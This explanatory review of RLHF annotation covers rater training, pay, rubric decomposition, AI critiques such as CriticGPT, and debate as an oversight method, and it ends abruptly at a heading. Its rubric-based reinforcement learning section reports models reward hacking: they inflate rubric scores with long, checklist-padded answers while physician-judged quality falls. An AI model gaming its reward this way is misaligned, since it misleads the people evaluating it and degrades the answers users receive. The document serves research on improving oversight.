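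In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to choose the way an algorithm assumes they do, whereas researchers usually try to make preference models describe people better. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle gains or loses points as it crosses a grid, and then compared pairs of routes.

The researchers trained one group to prefer the route that collected more points (the partial return model) and another to prefer the route whose moves fell least short of the best available (the regret model). A winning lottery ticket illustrates the difference, because the result was good even if buying it was a bad decision.

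With ten people per group, each kind of training significantly shifted choices towards its target. When participants moved to a different game, the effect persisted for partial-return training but not for regret training. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect the calculations had tired them out.

Changing only the question had smaller effects. In groups of nine, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices towards the partial return model. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in the same game. In a version with random events, a third wording significantly moved choices towards the regret model, although the researchers had intended to move them towards a different model.

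One objection is that training raters to follow a formula makes their choices fit it, so the fit is no longer evidence about what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their training changes only how people express their preferences. They could test this in the game because they had taught everyone the same point values and could see whether the learned reward led to good play. Rewards learned from trained raters usually led to good play more often than those learned from untrained raters, but not for the group trained on partial return in the original game.

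For reports, no one can give raters the true point values in advance, so a project would see the better fit but not know whether it had lost something people care about. The method also has limited use for most current language-model training because, as the researchers point out, that training usually treats a response as a single decision, which largely removes the difference between these preference models. The effect of question wording is more relevant, since "Which report is more useful?" and "Which report reflects better research?" could easily have different answers.

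The seriousness of the objection depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the developer's judgment, provide evidence about facts, or have the authority to decide. Training raters to agree makes sense for the first role, much as it does for exam markers. It is riskier when raters provide evidence, because a shared rule can lead them all to make the same error. If raters are supposed to decide on behalf of the public, training them to agree would mean that the developer tells them what to decide.

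### Time, fatigue and pay

Most of the available evidence on whether extra time helps raters comes from observing how long people choose to take. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that a model had suggested. Those who spent more time overall were more accurate, although they also changed more labels that had been right. But the average time was 55 seconds for both correct and incorrect answers. Careful people may simply work more slowly, in which case making careless raters spend longer would help little. Randomly giving some raters ten minutes with reports A and B and others an hour would show how much the extra time helps.

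People also sped up in that study, from an average of 71 seconds per item on the first three items to 48 on the rest. This could be practice or declining effort. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports clearer signs of fatigue, though from only three raters. As they worked through seven batches, they gave longer runs of identical labels. For two of them, runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch on, when agreement was also falling fastest.

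A similar check works for pairwise labels if the project randomises which output appears on the left. Runs of "left" or "right" should then average two labels, and about one run in 16 should be five or more labels long. A rater whose runs keep getting longer may need a break.

Speed alone is a poor reason to exclude a rater. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters' median times per pair of stories ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept a fast rater who was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace. Excluding this rater would have changed win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points.

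That last test can miss a careless rater. If five raters prefer one system 60% of the time and a sixth clicks at random, removing the sixth changes the overall win rate by only 1.7 points. Comparing the fast rater's labels with gold labels would be more informative.

Paying raters per label discourages them from checking claims. Suppose a project pays $10 for comparing two reports that take twenty minutes to read. A rater who only reads them earns $30 an hour, while one who spends another two hours checking 40 claims earns about $4.30 an hour. Gooding and colleagues instead paid raters a daily rate, however many items they completed. A daily rate removes the financial penalty for checking but doesn't reward it.

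*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models rating work as a contract in which a company sets the pay and the rater chooses how carefully to work. It notes that preference labels often can't be checked against a correct answer, and that the trained model's performance is weak evidence of any one rater's effort. The analysis is theoretical and includes no experiment on pay.

Bonuses for accuracy may have to be impractically large. Suppose checking each report's main claim takes six minutes of a rater's time, worth $3, and makes the label 10 percentage points more likely to be right. If the project compares one label in ten with a gold label, it would have to pay a $300 bonus for each match to cover the rater's time. Paying the $3 directly is simpler, especially if the rater has to write down what the source measured.

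### Raters who consult a model

A rater can also save time by asking a chatbot which output is better. The label looks like any other, because a click on A or B contains no text that could reveal the chatbot's use. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) studies how to assess such data without gold labels.

Undeclared chatbot use can make a dataset look better than it is. Suppose raters working alone are right 70% of the time and make independent errors. Two of them will then agree on 58% of pairs. If 40% of raters instead copy the same chatbot, which is right 75% of the time, average accuracy rises only to 72%, but agreement rises to about 66%. The raters who copy the chatbot all share its errors, so a majority vote removes fewer of them than the higher agreement suggests.

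Some projects allow these tools openly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained reward models, let its raters use search engines and leading language models. Raters read the responses themselves but also saw a model's verdict on whether each response was correct. Open use can introduce the same shared errors, since *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers anchored on a model's suggestions in an ambiguous task. But researchers know which model the raters used and can record its verdicts. A ban is hard to enforce when people work on their own computers, so asking raters to declare each use, without penalizing them for it, will probably produce more accurate records.

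### When a specialist is worth the price

Pay for experts varies widely. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 for a question that took 15 to 30 minutes, which is $6.50 to $13 an hour, compared with $31 for Hwang and colleagues and $250 for Yasunaga and colleagues. Whether one specialist is worth paying as much as several generalists depends mainly on whether the generalists make the same mistakes as each other.

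Suppose a generalist is right 70% of the time and a specialist 90%. If the generalists' errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three generalists, 84% with five and 90% with nine. A specialist's judgment is then worth up to nine times the price of a generalist's. If instead one pair of outputs in five misleads every generalist, and each is right on 87.5% of the other pairs, a single generalist is still right 70% of the time, but no panel of generalists can exceed 80%.

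A pilot can show which case applies. Both groups judge the same 50 or so pairs, including some that look easy but contain a hidden error, and the project team compares their choices with gold labels.

| Pilot result | Who should judge |
|---|---|
| Generalists make scattered errors, and a majority of them is usually right | Several generalists |
| Generalists agree with each other but not with the gold labels | A specialist |
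| Specialists are accurate but dislike answers that the intended users find helpful | Specialists for accuracy, intended users for usefulness |
| Specialists disagree but can explain what each of them values | Several specialists, with a more specific question |
| Specialists disagree and cannot say what evidence would settle it | Neither group |

Projects can save money by sending specialists only the difficult items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts classifying texts agreed with each other 93% of the time when several language models agreed, but only 60% when the models disagreed. Disagreement between models is therefore a cheap way to find hard cases, though one specialist may not be enough to resolve them. A project should also send specialists a random sample of the apparently easy items, since a polished but flawed report can mislead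 all the models.

Even specialists sometimes have too little information to rate outputs reliably. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated AI-written analyses of a cancer dataset. Their ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of AI system in the study. The intraclass correlation for a single expert's rating was −0.15, so the ratings did not reliably distinguish one analysis from another. The correlation for non-experts was little better, at 0.11. The sample was very small, but it isn't clear that adding a third expert would have helped.

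These cases need a different source of evidence, such as rerunning the analysis or waiting for a result. If reports A and B disagreed about whether a new low-emission zone will reduce admissions over the next ten years, no rater could know today which forecast was right. Raters could still judge which report describes the existing studies correctly, but the project shouldn't record their answers as judgments of the forecast.

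## Splitting a judgment into smaller questions

A rater who can't say which of two long reports is better may still be able to say whether one sentence matches its source. Decomposition replaces the overall judgment with several smaller ones and combines the answers. People often agree well on narrow questions, but there is much less evidence that the combined answer is more accurate than a single overall judgment. The method of combining the answers can also change which output is rated higher.

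### Four ways to split

One way is to divide the output into parts. Raters go through a report sentence by sentence and mark each error and its type. In report B, they would mark the sentence about hospital admissions. Training can then lower the reward for that sentence, whereas a preference label counts for or against all 2,500 words. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues used this approach in their 2023 work on fine-grained feedback, which Hosking and colleagues describe as RLHF with detailed criteria and scores for spans of text.

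Splitting by criterion means asking several questions about the whole output. The rater reads both reports, then records which is more accurate, which covers more and which is clearer. The same criteria apply to every prompt, so they are easy to set up but describe a particular user's needs only vaguely.

Rules and checklist items turn criteria into yes-or-no questions. For DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, in 2022, raters judged whether a response broke one particular rule, such as a ban on threats. Many recent rubrics contain items written for a single prompt. For the question about low-emission zones, an item might be "states what each cited study measured". If w is an item's weight and s is 1 when the output meets it and 0 otherwise, the usual score is the share of the total weight that the output earns:

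score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Recursion is used for outputs too long for one person to judge. Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it in 2021 to train a model to summarise whole books. The model summarises short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remains. Each rater compares summaries of text from just one level below, so nobody has to read the whole book. If report A were 200 pages long, some raters would check each chapter summary against its chapter, and others would check the final summary against the chapter summaries.

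### Whether splitting helps people

*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) tested whether people agree more when they judge criteria separately. Three raters compared 200 pairs of texts, which were randomly divided into two groups. For one group, they simply chose the better text. For the other, they first scored five qualities (fit with the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic) and then made an overall choice. The raters agreed more on the separate qualities than on the direct choices, and scoring the qualities first also raised agreement on the overall choice.

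The test was small, with 100 pairs in each group, and the two groups contained different pairs. With agreement near 70%, a gap of up to about nine percentage points could be due to chance. The test also had no gold labels. Raters who have just scored the same five qualities will probably base their choice on those qualities, which raises agreement even if they don't notice more errors.

Agreement on narrow questions seems to depend on how concrete they are. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judging whether a chatbot's response broke one named rule agreed in 88.9% of 90 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.76. But splitting a vague question can leave the parts just as vague. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) used ratings of arguments on many dimensions of quality, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.40 among experts and 0.37 among novices. These figures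 come without a matching overall judgment of the same material, so they don't measure the benefit of splitting.

In the RankME study, ratings of overall quality became much less reliable when raters judged three qualities together. Judging each quality in a separate task adds a lot of reading when outputs are long, though. Reading reports A and B three times would take an hour instead of twenty minutes.

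AI raters gain little from splitting when the goal is to predict which output people prefer. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people chose the report they preferred in each of 80 pairs of research reports. An evaluation system that used 20 to 39 criteria per task and looked up some of the evidence matched 69 of their choices. The system's underlying model matched 67 when it made one overall judgment of each pair. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.75 to 8.75 percentage points. When Jahan and colleagues gave GPT-4o definitions of nine criteria for judging long answers, its accuracy rose only from 69.4% to 69.8%.

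Human choices may be the wrong standard. If most raters preferred report B despite its error, an evaluation that caught the error would match fewer of them. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a second test on edited reports, in which people had confirmed whether each edit made the report better, worse or neither. The system recognised 32 of 40 improvements but only 19 of 40 deteriorations. When it scored each report separately on criteria with the same coverage, it recognised 6 improvements and 14 deteriorations. Direct comparison evidently mattered a great deal, even with the judgment already split into smaller questions. These counts are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same examples to set the threshold for calling a tie.

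### The same scores with opposite winners

Suppose a careful rater scores the two reports from 1 to 10 on three criteria. Report B gets a 4 for accuracy because its central claim is false.

| | Accuracy | Coverage | Clarity | Equal weights | Half the weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6.67 | 7.25 |
| Report B | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7.00 | 6.25 |
| Winner | A | B | B | B | A |

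The rater has found the error, yet equal weights still make B the winner. If accuracy has weight a and the other two criteria share the rest equally, A's lead is

5a − 3(1 − a) = 8a − 3

so A wins only if accuracy has more than 37.5% of the weight. Whoever sets the weights decides the label, possibly months before any rater sees the reports.

Good weights can't make up for an error that the rater misses. A rater who never opens the study might give B an 8 for accuracy. A's lead is then 4a − 3, so A wins only if accuracy has more than 75% of the weight. The separate accuracy question helps mainly if it prompts the rater to check the study.

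### Where the weights come from

The simplest option is to fix the weights in advance. Wu and colleagues give 30% each to meeting the request and to evidence, and 20% each to insight and readability. Anyone can inspect and dispute such weights, but they are the same for a medical question as for a travel plan.

The weights people say they give to different qualities only partly match how they rate responses. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people scored the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100 and then rated chatbot responses. Average importance was 89 for factual content, 90 for helpfulness and 87 for fluency, so the answers hardly distinguish between these qualities. People who gave a quality higher priority did favour models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored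 higher on measures of it computed from the text. Response length, which the survey never mentioned, was among the features most strongly associated with ratings. Information about the individual improved predictions of later choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

A project can also learn the weights from preference labels, as Jahan and colleagues did for their nine criteria. Their formula was 68% accurate, compared with 69% for the best AI rater. A formula with nine weights is much easier to inspect than an AI rater, and its result doesn't depend on the order of the answers.

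Those weights are better for prediction than for training. Relevance got a weight of −0.31, so a more relevant answer scores lower if the other criteria are equal. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers may score well on relevance and still lose. Relevance may also be correlated with coherence and completeness, which would keep the regression from reliably separating their effects. Either way, a model trained to maximise this score could raise it by giving less relevant answers.

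For role-play conversations, Quan trained a reward model in which separate components predict six qualities and a small network learns how to weight them. Accuracy on people's overall preferences rose from 56% to 68%, but the weighting stage also used human labels that the earlier version wasn't trained on. In the wider comparison with other reward models, the gain was 6 to 8 percentage points. An AI rater labeled the separate qualities, so people didn't have to.

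### When a weighted sum is the wrong shape

Fixed weights let a strength offset a weakness at a constant rate, but people don't always judge this way. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites a study of priorities for kidney transplants in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't express. An official might similarly reject any report that scores below 5 for accuracy, however clear it is, and Report B would then lose under every set of weights.

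Kitch and Shah prove that for some preferences of this kind, the best-fitting weighted sum predicts overall scores about as badly as random guessing. Unevenly distributed data can also make the wrong criterion appear most important. Their alternative method assumes only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. It fits the most flexible rule that satisfies this condition, with a penalty for departing from a weighted sum, and uses held-out data to set the size of the penalty.

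A better formula could remove only part of the error in predicting hotel ratings. Their method cut that part by up to 69% compared with a weighted sum. But the gain was modest next to the noise in the ratings, so the method seems more useful for learning what evaluators value than for predicting an individual score.

A project can ask raters for an overall judgment after the separate ones instead of calculating it with a formula. A rater can then decide that a false central claim outweighs everything else, but different raters will combine the same scores differently. Kitch and Shah estimate that if every reviewer for a machine-learning conference had combined the criteria in the same way, nearly 16% of decisions on papers would have changed. The estimate uses a simplified model of the decision process and doesn't show which decisions were better. A reviewer who departs from the common rule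 may have noticed a flaw that none of the criteria covered.

### Rubrics learned from preferences

Writing a good rubric for every prompt takes more of an expert's time than choosing between two reports. Lv and colleagues used their 5,651 preference labels to train a model that writes a weighted rubric for each new research question. During training, the model proposes several rubrics per question. An AI rater scores the preferred and the rejected report from 1 to 10 on every item of each rubric, and each report's scores are averaged using the rubric's weights. A rubric gets +1 if the preferred report has the higher average and −1 if it doesn't. The reward also includes an AI rater's opinion of the rubric itself and a penalty for faulty formatting.

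| How the project judged held-out pairs | Matches experts' choice |
|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5, one overall judgment of the pair | 59.9% |
| Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question | 60.8% |
| Trained rubric writer, AI opinion of the rubric only | 61.5% |
| Trained rubric writer, preference labels only | 64.8% |
| Trained rubric writer, both | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance, at least on pairs that Lv and colleagues had selected to be close. Splitting the question improved GPT-5's score by less than one point, so the human labels seem to have contributed more than the rubric format. With about 565 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of around two points, so the last two rows are statistically indistinguishable.

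Lv and colleagues conclude that the trained model has closed most of the gap to the experts' 71.4% agreement, but that rate isn't a ceiling on the model's score. A model that always picked the better report would match the experts' majority votes between 71% and 92% of the time, depending on how the experts' disagreements arose. The trained model could therefore be near its limit or far below it.

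The rubrics also worked as a training signal. A report-writing system trained with them scored 49.3 overall on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 43.4 for one trained with GPT-5's rubrics and 42.9 for one trained with the general rubric. AI raters scored the reports on comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability, but not on whether their claims were true.

A learned rubric can repeat its raters' mistakes while looking more objective than a preference label. If most experts choose report B, an item such as "presents the main effect as a clear figure" helps a rubric get +1, and an item that reveals the misread study makes it lose the point. The resulting checklist looks like a definition of quality, although part of it describes what misled the experts.

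### Answers that influence one another

Averaging several criteria should cancel some random error, but only if the errors are independent. If each of k scores has error variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Averaging scores on five criteria cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single score's if the errors are independent, but only to 68% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6, about what one and a half independent scores would achieve. Errors become correlated in this way when a rater's overall impression carries over from one answer to the next, which makes a long form much less precise than it appears.

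A high correlation between scores doesn't prove that this problem is present. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), users' ratings of response quality and task completion correlated at 0.793 across 776 conversations, but better responses probably complete more tasks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, warns that raw correlations like this mostly reflect real links between abilities. Even after statistical correction, the estimated spill-over for the same human markers ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

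Giving each criterion to a different rater is a more reliable safeguard than a statistical correction. If one person checks only accuracy, their opinion of the summary box can't affect the scores for coverage and clarity. It can still affect the accuracy score unless the project removes the formatting first.

### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Counting errors by part gives a central mistake the same weight as a trivial one. If report B has 125 sentences and one is false, 99.2% of its sentences pass, even if the conclusion depends on the false one. A report of the same length with a sound conclusion and misspelt place names in three sentences would score lower, at 97.6%. Raters therefore need to record how much each error matters to the conclusion, which requires some knowledge of the whole report.

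Some errors appear only when the parts are read together. Report B could say that nitrogen dioxide fell by a third, and then that nitrogen dioxide can aggravate asthma. Both sentences might be true, but under the heading "Fewer hospital visits" they would lead the official to the same false conclusion. A rater who saw them one at a time would find no error to mark.

A related weakness of recursion is that higher-level raters can't see a caveat that a lower summary leaves out. Suppose ten chapters each contain an important caveat, and each caveat independently has a 95% chance of surviving into its chapter summary. The chance that all ten survive is only 60%. Letting the top-level rater open the chapter that supports the main conclusion would catch some of these losses, but would require more reading.

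A checklist covers only what its writer thought of. A final question such as "Does anything outside this list change your choice?" lets raters report anything it missed, and their answers show which items to add.

### When a model trains on the list

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, an AI rater checks each output against a checklist, and the weighted score becomes the reward. The model learns whatever earns points, including ways to satisfy the checklist without improving the answer (known as reward hacking).

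In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate mistakes in applying the rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. To find the mistakes, they had three stronger AI raters check rubric items for which a model had just begun to earn credit. When GPT-4o-mini, a weak rater, gave the rewards in medical training, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. When a stronger AI rater gave the rewards, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

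About 36% of the wrong credits went to outputs that met only some of an item's requirements. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports the opposite tendency, that AI raters were stricter than experts, but it also suggests that partly met items are the likely reason. Items with one requirement each would leave less room for interpretation.

Using a stronger AI rater did not fix the gaps in the rubric. After medical training with that rater, the three reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

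The rubrics' content is a plausible explanation. Items that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that penalise errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that AI raters made all the comparisons. But report B would clearly score higher on similar rubrics, because it has the table, the references and a figure for the effect.

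*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the items. After medical training, a small model's score on the standard rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria. When the researchers edited answers before training, naming one more concrete item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

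Their remedy is to group items and give credit only if the model meets every item in the group. Suppose three items have weight 1 each. In a plain sum, meeting one more always earns 1 point. If credit requires all three and the model meets each of the other two 20% of the time, meeting this one earns 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 points on average. If it meets each of the other two 90% of the time, meeting this one earns 2.43 points, so the model gains most by completing a group it has nearly finished. But grouping also compounds rater errors. If an AI rater judges each of five items correctly 95% of the time, it gets all five right only 77% of the time.

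Grouping the medical items without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost quality. Having the AI rater give one overall score using the whole checklist recovered nearly 40%, which suggests that a simple overall judgment can do as well as a more elaborate one. The full method also adds conditions that cancel a group's credit. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

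The damage also varied by subject. In writing and general dialogue, two AI raters without a rubric preferred the trained model. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so an AI rater's overall judgment is not a reliable check either.

Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random set of items at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises items during training in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs them before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* also includes a warning signal. Every 20 steps, a stronger AI rater regrades the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts. A growing gap between its scores and the training rater's suggests that the model is exploiting the training rater's mistakes. Both raters use the same rubric, though, so this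 check can miss flaws in the rubric. To find them, a project could have people compare outputs from before and after training without seeing the rubric.

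## Helping raters with critiques and debate

Raters who answer smaller questions still have to find the errors themselves. A model can help by writing a critique, a list of faults for the rater to check. With critiques, people find more faults but also accept more false ones. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the rater decides between them. The evidence for debate is mixed, and it seems most useful when the rater can't consult the source directly.

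### Finding a fault and confirming one

Both methods rely on faults being easier to confirm than to find. Looking up every claim in reports A and B would take a rater about two hours. If report B's central claim is wrong, and a critique names the study behind it and quotes what the study measured, the rater can confirm the error in three minutes.

Some faults are harder to confirm. A critique might claim that report A ignores an important study. To reject that claim, the rater has to find out whether the study exists and whether it would change the report's conclusion. This could easily take longer than checking a citation, so a rater short of time may believe the critique without checking it.

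### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to imitate human-written critiques. They asked raters to find flaws in short summaries, each covering one topic from a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. For each summary, one rater worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

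Raters with critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. When the model had written the summary, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for raters working alone. They also rated these summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but raters also found more serious ones.

These figures could look good even if raters accepted whatever the model suggested, and raters left about 85% of the critiques they adopted unedited. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Raters given critiques found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without them. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71%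 of the assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% of those from raters working alone.

Assistance increased both valid and invalid critiques per summary by more than half, although the share that were valid was almost the same with and without it. Assisted raters produced 0.96 valid critiques per summary, and unassisted raters produced 0.62. Those shares imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with assistance and 0.23 without.

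The experiment doesn't show whether finding more flaws would improve preference labels. A rater who finds three more minor flaws in each of two summaries may still prefer the same summary as before. Saunders and colleagues first tried having raters compare outputs, but found that task harder to work with and switched to having them list flaws.

### CriticGPT and its inserted bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They used RLHF on people's ratings of critiques to train CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

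It is hard to rate a critique of code without knowing what is wrong with the code, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. When the contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, they knew at least one error a good critique should mention. AI critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests, probably because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

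CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors from the same pool who reviewed code without help. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per item. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The natural errors came from answers in which an earlier rater had found a clear problem, so the test left out the errors that people usually miss.

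McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is imperfect because the critic had selected the answers in the first group, and some reviewers may have accepted false criticisms.

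### Catching more faults and inventing more

Longer critiques caught more bugs, but they also contained more trivial complaints and more bugs that didn't exist. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues had the system generate 28 critiques of each answer and keep the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ favours longer critiques, which miss less and invent more.

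People can improve the trade-off by deleting the model's false comments. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often removed some of its comments and occasionally added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of contractors working alone. These assisted reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than the reviews contractors wrote alone. CriticGPT alone did not match this combination at any setting of λ.

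McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would produce the best preference labels. A simple calculation shows that it depends on the raters. Suppose exactly one of two reports contains a serious error. A critic finds it with probability c, and invents an equally serious fault in the sound report with probability f. If the rater believes every critique, and guesses when both reports or neither have a reported fault, the chance of choosing the sound report is

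½ + (c − f) / 2

| Critic | Finds the real error | Invents a fault | Right, if the rater believes everything | Right, if the rater rejects half the invented faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60% | 5% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Thorough | 80% | 30% | 75.0% | 82.5% |

A more thorough critic is better only for raters who can reject enough of its false claims. Before deciding how long the lists of critiques should be, a project team could measure how well raters do this by showing them some critiques known to be false.

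These critics are old, and we can learn little about newer ones from their error rates. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides harder material for testing critics: long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with errors marked by experts. On some of these tasks, the experts still outperformed the best models tested. The marked errors also make it possible to check whether a judge found the real error. Most earlier studies of AI help recorded only whether people reached the right verdict, so someone who rejected report B because of an imaginary spelling mistake would have counted as correct.

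### Debate and access to the source

A lone critic has no opponent to challenge its false claims. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, which adds an opponent. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. To compare reports A and B, one model would argue for A and another for B over several rounds, and then the rater would choose. The model arguing for A could point the rater to what the nitrogen dioxide study measured and answer false criticisms of A.

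The early human studies mostly used multiple-choice questions about short stories. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges one human-written argument for each of two answers. Quoted passages improved judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments to the passages did not clearly improve it further. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and again found no improvement.

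In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result when the debaters could read the story but the judges couldn't. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also got a better result with the same setup, using language models as the debaters.

| Study | Judges' access to the story | Arguments | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | One for each answer, by people | Quotations only | No clear gain |
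| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Up to five minutes | Arguments and counter-arguments, by people | Quotations only | 72.2% right, compared with 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden | Several rounds, by people or models | A single adviser | Debate more accurate |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden | Several rounds, by models | A single adviser | Debate more accurate |

The comparison groups help explain why the results differ. In the set-up researchers call consultancy, the single adviser argued for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time. In the two-round study, judges who saw no arguments were right 74.8% of the time, because they could search the story themselves. Judges could easily do better with debate than with an unreliable adviser, but no better than when they read the source themselves.

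Extra rounds alone don't explain the difference, since counter-arguments didn't help judges who could see the story. With both rounds of argument, judges were wrong 20.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% without them. This increase wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers strongly encouraged judges to abstain if unsure.

Michael and colleagues found evidence that more skilled debaters made judges more accurate, while more skilled advisers made them less accurate. Khan and colleagues likewise found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so were wrong more often, whereas in a debate greater skill also helps the side arguing for the truth.

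Comparing reports A and B could resemble either set-up. If the nitrogen dioxide study is free to read and easy to follow, raters may do better to read it than to read a debate about it. If it is behind a paywall or uses unfamiliar statistics, their position is closer to that of the judges who couldn't see the story.

### Debate with newer models

More recent studies have used factual claims instead of stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Human judges with different prior beliefs were right 70.1% of the time after a debate.

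*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. The 507 participants judged pairs of statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the group with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

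The rise of 16 percentage points probably exaggerates the benefit. The debate group started below chance, so random guessing after the debate would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The percentages fit 53 of 92 judges being correct after the debate, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%. A larger pool, which included people who later discussed their answers in groups, provides better evidence. In that pool, 61.3% were right after the debate, which is hard to attribute to chance but still leaves many errors.

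Judges' confidence helped identify the better judgments. Those who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the pool. Group discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy. Combining separate votes looked more promising and raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, but this result came from a reanalysis of the same data.

These experiments tested whether people could answer questions, but didn't train a model on their judgments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is closer to preference labelling, because it examines whether debate helps a weaker judge reward a stronger model's answers. It cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues in which debate was the most successful of four oversight games when the gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system was fixed. Success in all four games declined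 as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Critiques of critiques

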